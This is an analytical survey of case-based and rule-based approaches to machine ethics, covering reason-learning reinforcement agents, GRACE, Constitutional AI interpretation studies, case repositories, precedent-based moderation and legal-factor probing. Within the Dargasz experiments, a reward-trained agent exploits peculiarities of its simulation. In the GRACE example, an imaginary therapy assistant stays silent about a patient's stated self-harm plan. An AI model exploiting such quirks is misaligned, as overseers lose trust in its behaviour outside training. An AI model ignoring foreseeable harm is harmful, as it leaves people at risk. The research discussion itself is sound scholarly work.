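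In the third test, they varied the number of stored stories from one to seven. With more stories, the analogy component answered more questions correctly and left fewer unanswered. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, which was not a statistically significant change, so the extra stories did not help the component detect misleading resemblances.

In all three tests, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with what most participants had chosen. That is the right standard for a psychological model, but MoralDM's success is no reason to think that the convoy should go to the smaller camp.

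### Learning which reasons outrank which

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence proposed a way for a reinforcement learning agent to acquire moral reasons. Such an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn numerical rewards. The group combined reinforcement learning with Horty's earlier logic of reasons. Their agent also learns from corrections, using a method based on Canavotto and Horty's proposal for acquiring moral knowledge piece by piece.

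Their example is a simulated robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. It can learn two rules:

- someone is on the bridge → wait
- someone is drowning → rescue them

Suppose the robot knows both rules but has not learned which takes priority, and a person on the bridge blocks its way to someone in the water.

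1. The robot finds that no next move satisfies both duties, so it picks one at random. Say it chooses to wait. A filter, called a moral shield, then blocks the move onto the bridge.
2. A moral judge tells the robot that it should have rescued the person in the water, because that person was drowning.
3. The robot adds this reason to its list if it is not there already, and ranks it above every rule it had been acting on.
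4. The next time the two duties conflict, the robot goes to the rescue.

The judge never has to state a general theory, and people find this kind of criticism easy to give. The result is a priority order among reasons, as in Horty's reason model, but the robot does not store the case. This makes a difference when reasons combine. One correction might rank danger to others above an engineer's promise of confidentiality, and another might rank it above grave harm to the client. If a new engineer then faces all three at once, the reason model leaves the decision open, because nobody has weighed danger against both opposing reasons together. The robot's method ranks single rules, so danger prevails because it outranks each of the others. Someone would have to give the robot a rule for the combination before the two weaker reasons could prevail together.

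*Acting for the Right Reasons* left testing to future work. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a version of the agent and tested it on small grids. The moral judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests do not show how the agent would perform with a human judge. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent had learned both reasons and the intended ranking. Dargasz then compared it with an agent trained by rewards alone, weighting the rewards so that the highest-reward behaviour would always put moral goals first.

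| In 1,000 test runs | Agent with learned reasons | Agent trained by rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent trained by rewards did better. It had learned that a drowning person would survive long enough for it to wait until the bridge was clear. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there in advance. The agent with learned reasons often delivered its package before anyone had fallen. All 44 of its pushes happened when the two duties conflicted, and each time it followed its ranking of them and hurried to rescue the drowning person.

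Dargasz objects that the successful agent exploited peculiarities of the simulation that it could not rely on at a real river. That is fair, but an agent that never considers whether it has time to wait is not obviously safer. In a version where a drowning person had a 30% chance of dying at each step, her agent kept rushing across the bridge. Over 1,000 runs, it saved 413 people and pushed 450 off the bridge. A ranking of reasons alone cannot represent probabilities, just as CATO's factors could not represent the number of outsiders who knew a secret.

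Other tests separated what the agent had learned about morality from what it had learned about getting around. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both agents mostly failed. In runs with someone in the water, the agent with learned reasons made 99 rescues in 396 runs, and the other made 61 in 791. The first agent's reasons still required it to rescue people, but it headed for the old spot. Retraining only its rescue skills solved the problem, whereas the other agent needed new reward weights and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating those weights took longer than the two-hour limit, while the agent with learned reasons made 568 rescues in 577 runs with someone in the water.

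*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of AI system, including language models. In GRACE, a moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the original AI system chooses among them, and a guard checks the choice before it takes effect. In the paper's example, an imaginary therapy assistant has learned to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Because his location is private, the assistant does nothing. An overseer objects that it should have reported the risk, since harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds foreseeable harm as a reason to report and ranks it above privacy.

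If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, his wish conflicts with the duty to report, and the system has not yet received a correction that ranks one above the other. GRACE then leaves the choice to the underlying AI system, which is the least transparent part of the design. That seems the wrong default, particularly when a life may be at stake. Horty's robot childminder, by contrast, could phone a parent in such a conflict. Jahn and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and they still plan to include human overseers in their studies.

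### Rules and cases compared

| | MedEthEx | MoralDM | Agents corrected by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program keeps | One rule | Solved stories and hand-written rules | Reasons and their ranking |
| Cases needed | Four, out of 18 possible | More than seven, since wrong answers persisted | At least one correction for each new reason |
| Outside those cases | Applies the rule to anything with scores | Analogy gives no answer if no story is similar enough | Chooses at random between unranked duties (GRACE leaves it to the AI system) |
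| Explanation it can offer | The rule and the scores | A similar story and the matching parts | The reason it acted on and what that reason outranked |
| Correcting an error | Add a case and learn again | Add or remove a story | Give one correction |

MedEthEx needed few cases because its designers had reduced every patient to three pairs of numbers. MoralDM's stories kept far more detail, so a new story could differ from the stored ones in many more ways. The number of corrections the agents need depends on how many reasons conflict. Ten reasons form 45 pairs, but an agent needs fewer corrections if the judge's rankings form a chain.

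An induced rule is most dangerous in situations that its source cases did not cover, because it still gives an answer there, with no sign that the answer is less reliable. Suppose a program had learned from the engineering board's opinions. In Case 82-2 there was no serious defect and disclosure was wrong. In Cases 84-5, 89-7 and 90-5 there was a danger and the engineer should not have gone along. The rule "speak out if the public is in danger" fits all four cases. So does "speak out if the client has brushed aside a warning of danger", because that happened in each of the last three. Now suppose an engineer finds dangerous wiring and the client promises to have it repaired the next morning. The two rules give different answers, and a program that has kept only the first will tell her to go to the authorities. If the program had kept the cases, she could see that none of the clients in those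 three had agreed to act, and could distinguish her situation from theirs.

The Andersons argue that a machine needs an explicit principle to justify what it does. A principle can clearly explain to the frightened patient that the health worker is pressing him because his refusal is not fully autonomous and would harm him. But if he asks why anyone should accept that rule, the answer lies in the verdicts it was learned from, which MedEthEx no longer consults. A program that cites a case can at least show him someone else's situation and how it was resolved. MoralDM's stories are less useful for this than the opinions in SIROCCO, because they record what people chose but not why.

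Keeping cases also makes some errors easier to correct. If one of MoralDM's stories has a bad verdict, removing the story ends its influence on later analogies. MedEthEx learned its rule from four cases, so one bad verdict could distort the rule for every patient, and somebody would need the original cases to repair it. If two patients have the same scores but deserve different treatment, no rule based only on those scores can be right for both. The designers would have to add a duty or a finer scale, then score the earlier cases again.

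A judge cannot always correct the agents, although they look easiest to correct because a single remark changes their behaviour. The procedure that Baum and colleagues published adds rankings but never removes them. If a judge first ranks rescue above waiting and later reverses this, both rankings remain. Taken literally, the procedure then lets each duty defeat the other, and the robot recognises neither. Baum and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent feedback to future work. A judge also cannot always correct how the agent carries out a duty. In Dargasz's version, the judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but the robot had learned only to avoid pushing people. The robot ignored the judge's complaint because it already had the right reason on its list.

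Revising moral judgements seems to require some memory of particular cases, but that memory may not be enough. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on examples of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to new examples without any explicit principle. He still concluded that people need principles when they question what they were first taught, because principles help identify the relevant difference between two similar cases.

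A designer can therefore learn a rule and keep the cases too, since they take little space to store. MoralDM ran rules and cases side by side, but automatically followed the rules whenever the two disagreed. It would be better to show the disagreement to a person, who could compare the rule with the nearest case and decide which to change.

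## Past judgements as guidance for language models

Companies that build language models also have to choose between rules and cases, and they have mostly relied on rules. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and use a model to apply it in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers a batch of harmful requests, then criticises and rewrites each answer in the light of a randomly picked principle. After several rounds of this, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits a randomly picked principle, and the developers use these judgements as feedback in further training.

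People write the principles in this method, but a model decides what they mean each time it applies one.

### Written principles and open texture

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that Hart's problem therefore returns. In its example, GPT-4 controls an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. Later, told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them longer might do more harm than good, so the word "harm" could support either decision.

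To measure how often readings differ, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. They asked five mid-sized open models whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two principles, one requiring a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

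If the only possible verdicts are yes and no, five judges tossing coins would fail to agree 94% of the time, so 85% is very poor. The 50% mark is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenter is enough to break a consensus. If five judges each independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, they would disagree on about half of the conversations.

The wording of the test probably raised these figures. Anthropic's original principles are instructions to choose whichever of two answers better supports, for example, freedom and equality. He and colleagues turned each principle into a requirement that a single answer must meet. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula doesn't recognise anyone's right to equality, so one judge could reasonably say that it breaks the requirement and another that the requirement doesn't apply. The results therefore show that models interpret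 absolute rules inconsistently, but are weaker evidence about the comparisons that Anthropic used in training.

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to tell the models how to read a rule. They wrote twelve instructions based on methods that courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in view of its purpose. (Fuller's truck on its pedestal is a vehicle in the park on a narrow reading but a monument on a purposive one.) Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though to different degrees and not for every rule. For the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, adding an instruction nearly always made the models more consistent. But only a few of the instructions improved consistency on the rule about humanity's benefit. Different instructions also led to different verdicts,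 so a developer still has to choose one, and lawyers have never agreed on which method of interpretation is right.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers measured disagreement about a conversation by its entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. With five judges, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered D. The judges here were one model given each of the twelve instructions in turn.

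| Original rule: a response must… | Revised rule: a response must… | Average D before | Average D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, reputation, property and so on | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

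The first revision changes what the rule demands, although most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions found no substantial change in meaning. Almost no ordinary conversation opposes or promotes torture, so the original rule left the judges unsure about nearly every case, while the new one is nearly always satisfied. A rule that no response could break would score a perfect 0 but give no guidance. He et al. acknowledge that consistent readings may not be the ones the rule's author intended.

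Developers could also borrow rules that legislators have carefully drafted. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 hostile prompts into themes such as fraud and discrimination, then had models criticise and revise their answers using penal-code articles on the relevant theme. GPT-5 rated 3.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's revised answers as harmful, compared with 14.5% under their version of Constitutional AI. Some of this improvement may have come from choosing rules to suit the prompt, since the constitutional version picked its principles at random. The prompts were also attempts to extract plainly harmful material, so the experiment provides little evidence about borderline cases. Courts decide those partly by looking at how earlier courts applied the same article, but the models received only the articles.

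He and colleagues list precedent as one of the ways to keep legal interpretation consistent, but they did not test it. Researchers at the University of Washington had already started working on it.

### Building a case repository

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to collect cases that could guide a model alongside written principles. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme on democratic input to AI. Each case pairs a question someone might ask an AI system with judgements about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. They began with legal advice and assembled 33 seed cases, many from an online forum where people ask for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says that the company sells users' data and shows advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

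In August 2023, twenty legal experts met online in six small workshops. For each seed case, they considered five types of answer:

- a warning that the question breaks the system's content policy
- a refusal that refers the user to a professional
- general advice without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites particular laws
- a follow-up question, such as whether the game is meant for children

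The experts said which types of answer they would accept and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on where the company operated, what data it collected, whether minors played the game, whether the advertisers also collected data, and how the terms of service were worded. Feng and colleagues call these considerations "key dimensions", but unlike HYPO's dimensions, they have no range of values and no record of which type of answer a given value favours.

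GPT-4 then took a seed case and one of the experts' considerations and wrote a specified number of variations. When asked for three versions that differed in what the advertisers did, it wrote one in which they collected no data, one in which they collected data separately, and one in which they shared data with the company.

HYPO's hypotheticals also changed one fact at a time, but GPT-4 changed more than the advertisers' conduct. The owner in the original case asks about legal strategy in general, while the owner in all three new versions asks specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent. The "millions of users" appear in one new version but become a "wide user base" and a "large footprint" in the other two. If people preferred a different type of answer for one version, the advertisers' conduct might not be the reason. A program that changed a single labelled slot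 would avoid this problem, although its cases would read less naturally.

In the last step, members of the public rate each type of answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct the generated cases. The ratings are a sensible way to find out which answers people will accept, but a layperson may not notice that a confident piece of legal advice is wrong. Because the ratings come without reasons, they could support at most what Horty calls the result model, which settles fewer new cases than the reason model does.

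Feng and colleagues described and illustrated a process but did not test whether a repository changes a model's behaviour. They were also still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgements. Two members of the group, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, tested a related idea using decisions that online communities had already made.

### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang first circulated their method in 2023. The account here follows the published version, by Chen and Zhang (2025), *Case Law Grounding*. It has three steps:

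1. Retrieve the fifteen past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one, as measured by embeddings.
2. Go through them one at a time and mark each as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. Give the new case the decision that is most common among the precedents. If there is a tie, the precedent closest to the new case decides it.

Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to remove a comment, and the method retrieves fifteen past comments. If five of them count as precedents, and moderators removed three of those and kept two, the method follows the majority and removes the new comment. Chen and Zhang call the precedents binding because whoever selects them cannot override the majority. Without the selection of precedents, this would be nearest-neighbour classification, a standard technique that gives a new item the most common label among its closest examples.

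Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the first, participants or a language model (a version of GPT-4) decided whether to keep or remove comments from three communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/Games, r/Coronavirus, and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. In the second, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, trying to match the ratings of either people who had seen toxic posts but had never been a target of them or people who had been a target. The study recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers from the matching communities and groups.

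For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written rules. The rules were either each community's published guidelines or a list adapted from the instructions given to the original toxicity raters. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the moderators had done or the group's average rating.

| Community or group | Gain over written rules when people chose the precedents | Gain when the model chose them |
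|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Had been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

The gains are large but come from small samples. The participants judged ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. After a standard correction for running five tests, the model's four significant gains would remain significant, but at most one of the participants' gains would.

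Precedents also had an advantage in this test because they came from the same moderators or raters whose decisions defined the right answer. They therefore contained information about local habits that the published rules left out. This supports using cases to reproduce a community's practice, but it does not show that the practice is good. Precedents from a biased team of moderators would have been equally useful for reproducing that team's decisions.

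Participants who selected precedents also gave a decision of their own, which did not have to follow the vote. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not measurably more accurate than decisions based on written rules, so reading similar cases did not noticeably help most people decide as the moderators had. Accuracy in these groups improved only when the selections were counted as votes, perhaps because this kept participants' own opinions out of the final step. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules, and the binding vote gave no clear gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's lenient moderation made the difference between rules and cases harder to see.

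A vote is easy to automate because it needs no theory of precedent, but it leaves out most of what lawyers do with cases. *Case Law Grounding* defines a precedent as a case similar enough to support the same decision, but its prompt had the model check only whether the new comment had some similarities to the old one. Under that weaker test, Case 82-2, which the ethics board distinguished, would have counted as a vote for Engineer A's silence. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that they reduced legal reasoning to a selection step, and see fuller analogical reasoning as a way to improve the method.

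Later researchers have extended the use of precedents to pictures. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a system that checks images against a content policy. Each precedent comes with an explanation of the earlier decision, which Case Law Grounding left out. In the paper's examples, these explanations correct both missed violations and false alarms, although selected examples cannot show how often the explanations help. ProEthica goes further by comparing cases part by part.

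### Similar texts and shared factors

Chen and Zhang's retrieval step requires little manual work. A computer converts each past decision into an embedding, and the method can move from video games to a pandemic without anyone drawing up a new list of features. CATO's designers, by contrast, had to choose a list of factors and mark them in every case by hand.

A drawback of embeddings is that nobody can see why two cases are close. One comment in Chen and Zhang's annotation tool invited readers to join a chat server for a Roblox game. Its nearest neighbours might be other comments about Roblox, chat servers, or promotions. A moderator cares mainly about the promotion, but the distance between two embeddings is a single number that does not separate these resemblances. With factors, the program can report that two comments share "promotes an outside group", and anyone who disagrees can challenge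 that label.

| | Text similarity | Explicit factors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a decided case | Automatic | Someone reads it and marks the factors |
| Moving to a new subject | Immediate | Someone draws up a new list of factors |
| Why a case came up | A number | The names of the shared factors |
| Fixing a bad match | Change the text or the embedding model | Correct the record or the list |
| Showing that a precedent forces a decision | Not possible | Possible under Horty's definitions |

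The last row matters most for moral questions. A similarity score cannot show whether a new case meets the reason model's conditions for following a precedent. A new case may be worded almost identically to an old one, yet one new fact, such as a client's promise to repair the wiring tomorrow, can make the precedent distinguishable.

Case Law Grounding leaves one useful record, the list of cases that somebody accepted as precedents. Two moderators who disagree can compare their lists and find the case they treated differently, but they would have to work out for themselves which feature of that case divided them.

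Language models might save people much of the work of marking factors in cases described in ordinary prose. A conventional program could then compare the cases by exact rules. Whether this division of labour is useful depends on how well models identify factors and whether they could compare the cases well without the program.

### Finding factors in a text

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models skip the first of these tasks. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025 and found that almost all of them presented scenarios with the morally relevant details already selected. It found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. An engineer normally learns about a situation through months of emails and site notes, so a high score on tidy dilemmas is weak evidence that a model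 would notice the sentence about the wiring.

CATO gives legal researchers the advantage of a fixed list of factors to look for. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 inside three small open models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used other models to generate nearly 7,000 short passages, each built around one factor, and about 900 with none. Human review of a sample of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

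When a language model reads a passage, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a factor was present in the passage. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average and five scored about 0.99, while five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

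These scores do not show that the models understand the factors. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage also scored almost perfectly, so the features may reflect typical phrases. The training and test passages were also generated the same way. A better test would keep the wording and change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. Zhang and Ashley propose such tests, along with trials on full judicial opinions.

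One of their findings shows why the difference matters. In the smallest model, the best single feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". Both factors favour the defendant, but the first suggests that the information was by nature poorly protected, and the second that the defendant obtained it honestly. A model that used this feature alone could confuse the two arguments.

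The method may eventually let inspectors examine features inside a language model that correspond to legal categories. So far, it shows that the model's activations contain information about a factor, but not that the model uses this information when generating arguments. To test whether it does, researchers would have to suppress or strengthen a feature and see whether the model's output changes. Zhang and Ashley leave this to future work.

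### Distinguishing cases

Li Zhang and Ashley had earlier tested the comparison itself, with Morgan Gray at Pittsburgh and Matthias Grabmair at the Technical University of Munich. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gave six language models pairs of invented trade secret disputes. Each dispute came as a list of four CATO factors, together with a version of CATO's hierarchy, so the models did not have to find anything in a text. Each of the three tasks had 253 problems.

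The first task was to list the distinctions, as CATO defined them. The second was to decide whether a lawyer could play a given distinction up, play it down, or both. A lawyer can play a distinction up if, for at least one conclusion higher in the hierarchy, the weaker case has no substitute for that distinction.

The third task was to list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasize and nobody can downplay. In the earlier CATO example, the absence of deception would not qualify, because the plaintiff could downplay it. An answer was correct only if it listed every significant distinction and nothing else.

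| Task | Five reasoning models | One model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a distinction can be played up or down | 64.8% to 92.1% | 30.0% |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11.5% to 34.0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last row as a collapse. Some of the fall is to be expected, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Qwen3 with reasoning got 78.7% of the second task right. At that rate, it would get four distinctions in a row right 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, which scored 92.1% on the second task, but no model did better than 34%. GPT-5 evidently had trouble with something beyond the separate judgements, perhaps with keeping track of them.

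The title's claim about thinking longer needs care. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 reasoning tokens (units of text) when its answer was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. We would expect this difference if harder problems both take longer and cause more mistakes. The comparison between two versions of Qwen3 suggests instead that reasoning helps, since the version with reasoning did much better on both of the harder tasks.

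All six models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The researchers produced the answer key with a small conventional program that applied the definitions exactly. This suggests that, even with stronger models, there is little reason to use a language model for this work once somebody has identified the factors, because the program does it without error. People would still have to check the factors and the hierarchy, but they could trace every later step.

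Neither study tested the whole procedure, from reading a long narrative to drawing a defensible distinction between cases. Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors, and Zhang and Ashley's passages were two to four sentences long. A moral version of the procedure would also need an agreed list of factors, which exists for trade secret law but not for most moral questions.

### Is a language model like a judge?

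In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) argues that judges and language models face the same kind of problem. A judge looks for a pattern in past decisions and extends it to a new dispute. If several extensions fit equally well, she chooses between them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. A model likewise extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Its developers use alignment training to try to make some higher value override the pattern when, for example, the most probable continuation would be a recipe for anthrax.

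Caputo pairs two legal theorists with two ways of guiding models. He relates Constitutional AI to Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should decide by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. One of Dworkin's examples is a woman who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident. Those decisions fit both a rule that covers only people at the scene and a rule that covers anyone whose shock was foreseeable. Dworkin held that the judge should choose the rule that makes better moral sense of the law.

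Caputo relates case-based methods to the work of Cass Sunstein, who describes legal reasoning as largely analogical. In Sunstein's view, judges can often agree that two cases are alike while disagreeing about the theory that explains why. Jonsen and Toulmin saw the same kind of agreement on their commission on human research. If Sunstein is right, a community could build a useful case base without first agreeing on a moral theory.

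Judges and models are most alike when they face Hart's problem, because both have to apply general words to facts that the rule-makers did not foresee. The disagreements that He and colleagues measured show how much room those words leave for interpretation. Caputo is also right that lawyers have thought about this for much longer than computer scientists.

His comparison between precedent and training data is weaker. Training data only influences a model, whereas a precedent binds even a judge who disagrees with it. Training data also includes novels, quarrels and advertisements, and most of it does not come from decided cases. A lawyer can ask a judge which precedent she relied on and then distinguish it, but a model's developers usually cannot say which texts produced a particular answer. A model that consults a separate case base, as in Case Law Grounding, is much more like a judge in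 this respect, because the decisions it relies on have been selected and listed.

Constitutional AI also departs from Dworkin, whose judge has to fit her principles together and reconcile them with past decisions. The training method picks one principle at random for each criticism, so that step doesn't require the model to consider how the principle fits with the others or with earlier answers. A developer who wanted something closer to Dworkin could give a model all the relevant principles and a set of decided cases, and ask for a reading that accounts for both. Case Law Grounding falls short of Sunstein too, because a vote among similar comments doesn't explain what makes them similar.

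A judge's decision also guides later judges, who can read her reasons, and a higher court can correct her. A chatbot's answer normally binds nobody, but its developers could store its answers as precedents. They would then need some equivalent of an appeal to correct mistakes. Case Law Grounding treats every stored decision as reliable, so if the system saved a model's wrong decision to remove a comment, that mistake would count as a vote for removing the next similar comment.

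## Whose moral verdicts bind, and what to do when they conflict

Courts sometimes have to follow precedents that they think mistaken, but it is much harder to see why anybody should follow a mistaken moral verdict. The main argument against using the legal method in ethics starts from this difference:

1. A legal precedent binds later courts because a court with the authority to decide the question decided it, and it binds them even if the decision was wrong.
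2. Nobody's decision makes a moral verdict correct.
3. If nobody had the authority to settle a question, a past verdict on it gives later judges a reason to follow it only so far as it is likely to be correct.
4. A stored moral verdict is therefore at most evidence of what is right.

The conclusion affects how people should use a case base. Suppose an engineer has thought hard about a dilemma and is 90% confident that she should keep quiet. She then learns that an ethics board, which gets such questions right 80% of the time, decided the same question in favour of disclosure. (Nobody knows how to measure a board's moral accuracy, so these figures are only illustrative.) If the verdict binds her, she must disclose, however confident she is in her own view. If it is evidence, her odds of 9 to 1 for silence fall to 9 to 4, so she is still about 69% confident and should keep quiet despite the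 verdict.

A second board that independently reached the same verdict would reduce her confidence to 36%. But if the second board had merely followed the first, its verdict would give her no new evidence. Following precedent therefore makes later verdicts less useful as evidence.

### Authority without a court

The first premise is true of law, but a decision's authority depends on which court made it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, model the civil courts of England and Wales. The UK Supreme Court's decisions bind every court below it, while those of the 170 or so County Courts bind no court, however well reasoned they are. The Supreme Court treats its own past decisions as binding but may depart from them when that seems right. *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* argues that, at least for the United States, formal models are wrong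 to treat a higher court's precedents and a court's own precedents alike.

A professional ethics board resembles a court with a narrow jurisdiction. The engineers' board can tell members of the society what their code requires, and because they chose to join, they have some reason to accept its reading even when they disagree with it. But if the board had approved of Engineer A's silence and the faulty wiring had then killed a tenant, we could still ask whether he had done wrong, even though he had followed the code as the board read it. A program can treat the board's opinions as something like precedents when it advises engineers about their code, but it needs some further reason to trust the board when it advises them about what is right.

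Another reply is that morality demands that we treat like cases alike. If the board condemns one engineer's silence and excuses another's in the same circumstances, the first engineer has a fair complaint, even if he cannot show which verdict was right. But the board could meet his complaint either by withdrawing the first verdict or by applying it to the second engineer too. And the tenants of a dangerous building gain nothing from learning that the board left some earlier tenants in ignorance too. Fairness is a reason to keep verdicts consistent, but it does not give the earlier verdict priority over the later one.

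Horty's justification of precedent challenges the third premise, because it gives people a reason to follow a decision that may be wrong. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he justifies precedent partly as a form of social coordination, in which courts with different values build one ranking of reasons for the whole society, one decision at a time. Jack and Jo need to coordinate in their household too. Jack may think that nine is too young to stay up, but if he ignores Jo's decision, the children will take every request to the softer parent. He has also agreed to respect her decisions, so he has a reason to follow this one whether or not it was wise.

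This is a good reply for groups whose members have agreed to share their decisions, on matters such as bedtimes, where having a common answer is worth more than having the best one. Warning people about a danger is mostly not such a matter, and the tenants never agreed to let engineers settle it among themselves.

Sunstein observed that people can agree on a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. This does not change the argument's conclusion, but it strengthens the evidence. If a utilitarian and a believer in strict duties both condemn an engineer's silence, a mistake in either theory is less likely to explain the verdict. However, one member of a board may condemn the silence in Case 90-5 because deaths outweigh a client's losses, and another because a promise to conceal a mortal danger is void. These members will disagree about a later case in which an engineer has freely promised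 to keep quiet about a minor hazard. Under the reason model, a board records its reason, which is what these members disagree about. If they record only the verdict, they are left with the weaker result model.

### Is analogy a kind of reasoning?

All these replies assume that people can tell when a new case is like an old one. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin doubt that analogy is a distinct form of reasoning. Any two situations are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so a person comparing them has to know which resemblances matter. If she uses a general rule to identify them, that rule decides the new case and the old one is only an illustration. If she has no rule, she is relying on intuition, and someone with a different intuition has no reason to defer to hers. They think an earlier ruling can constrain a court only if the court treats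 it as a rule governing every case it covers, until someone with the authority overrules it.

Some philosophers welcome the idea that a rule does the work. Shecaira (2013) defends a schema, due to the philosopher Bruce Waller, that presents analogies in ethics and law as deductions. The engineers' board's analogy between Engineer A and Case 84-5 would look like this:

1. The engineer in Case 84-5, who carried on after his client refused to pay for a site representative, acted wrongly.
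2. The most plausible reason for thinking so is the principle that engineers must not go along with a client who dismisses a safety warning.
3. The principle also covers Engineer A.
4. Anyone who accepts the verdict in Case 84-5 must therefore, to be consistent, accept that Engineer A acted wrongly.

Shecaira holds that moral philosophers and judges characteristically argue this way, and that analogies that do not fit the schema are defective or at least inferior. The schema is useful because it makes an analogy easier to attack, but much depends on the second step. The principle "Engineers must not carry on with dangerous construction work" explains the verdict in Case 84-5 about as well, but it does not cover Engineer A, who was inspecting a finished building. The board cannot choose between the two principles without judging whether a site representative and faulty wiring are alike in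 the way that matters, and the rule was supposed to replace that judgement.

That judgement can rest on expertise rather than a hunch. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman accept that an analogy begins with a perception of similarity, but they argue that what people perceive depends on their knowledge, experience and training. Lawyers have learned the law's categories, so they notice legal resemblances that other people miss. On this account, lawyers who notice such a resemblance are neither applying a rule nor making one up. Schauer and Spellman also cite the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought that lawyers, as professional experts, could see when two cases were "the same".

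This seems to be the best answer to Alexander and Sherwin, since it explains how lawyers can agree about which cases are alike before anyone has stated a rule. It is less convincing in ethics. A birdwatcher can check her identification in a field guide, and a lawyer finds out whether the court accepted her analogy. Moral judges get no comparable correction, so when ethicists agree that two dilemmas are alike, their agreement may come from shared training rather than insight.

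Horty's definitions give another partial answer. Once people have agreed on the factors, a program can calculate whether a precedent forces a verdict, so this step does not rely on intuition. People can still distinguish the precedent, so it is not a fixed rule either. But Alexander and Sherwin can ask how people arrived at the list of factors. A moral program can only partly address this question, by showing its users the factors and letting them object.

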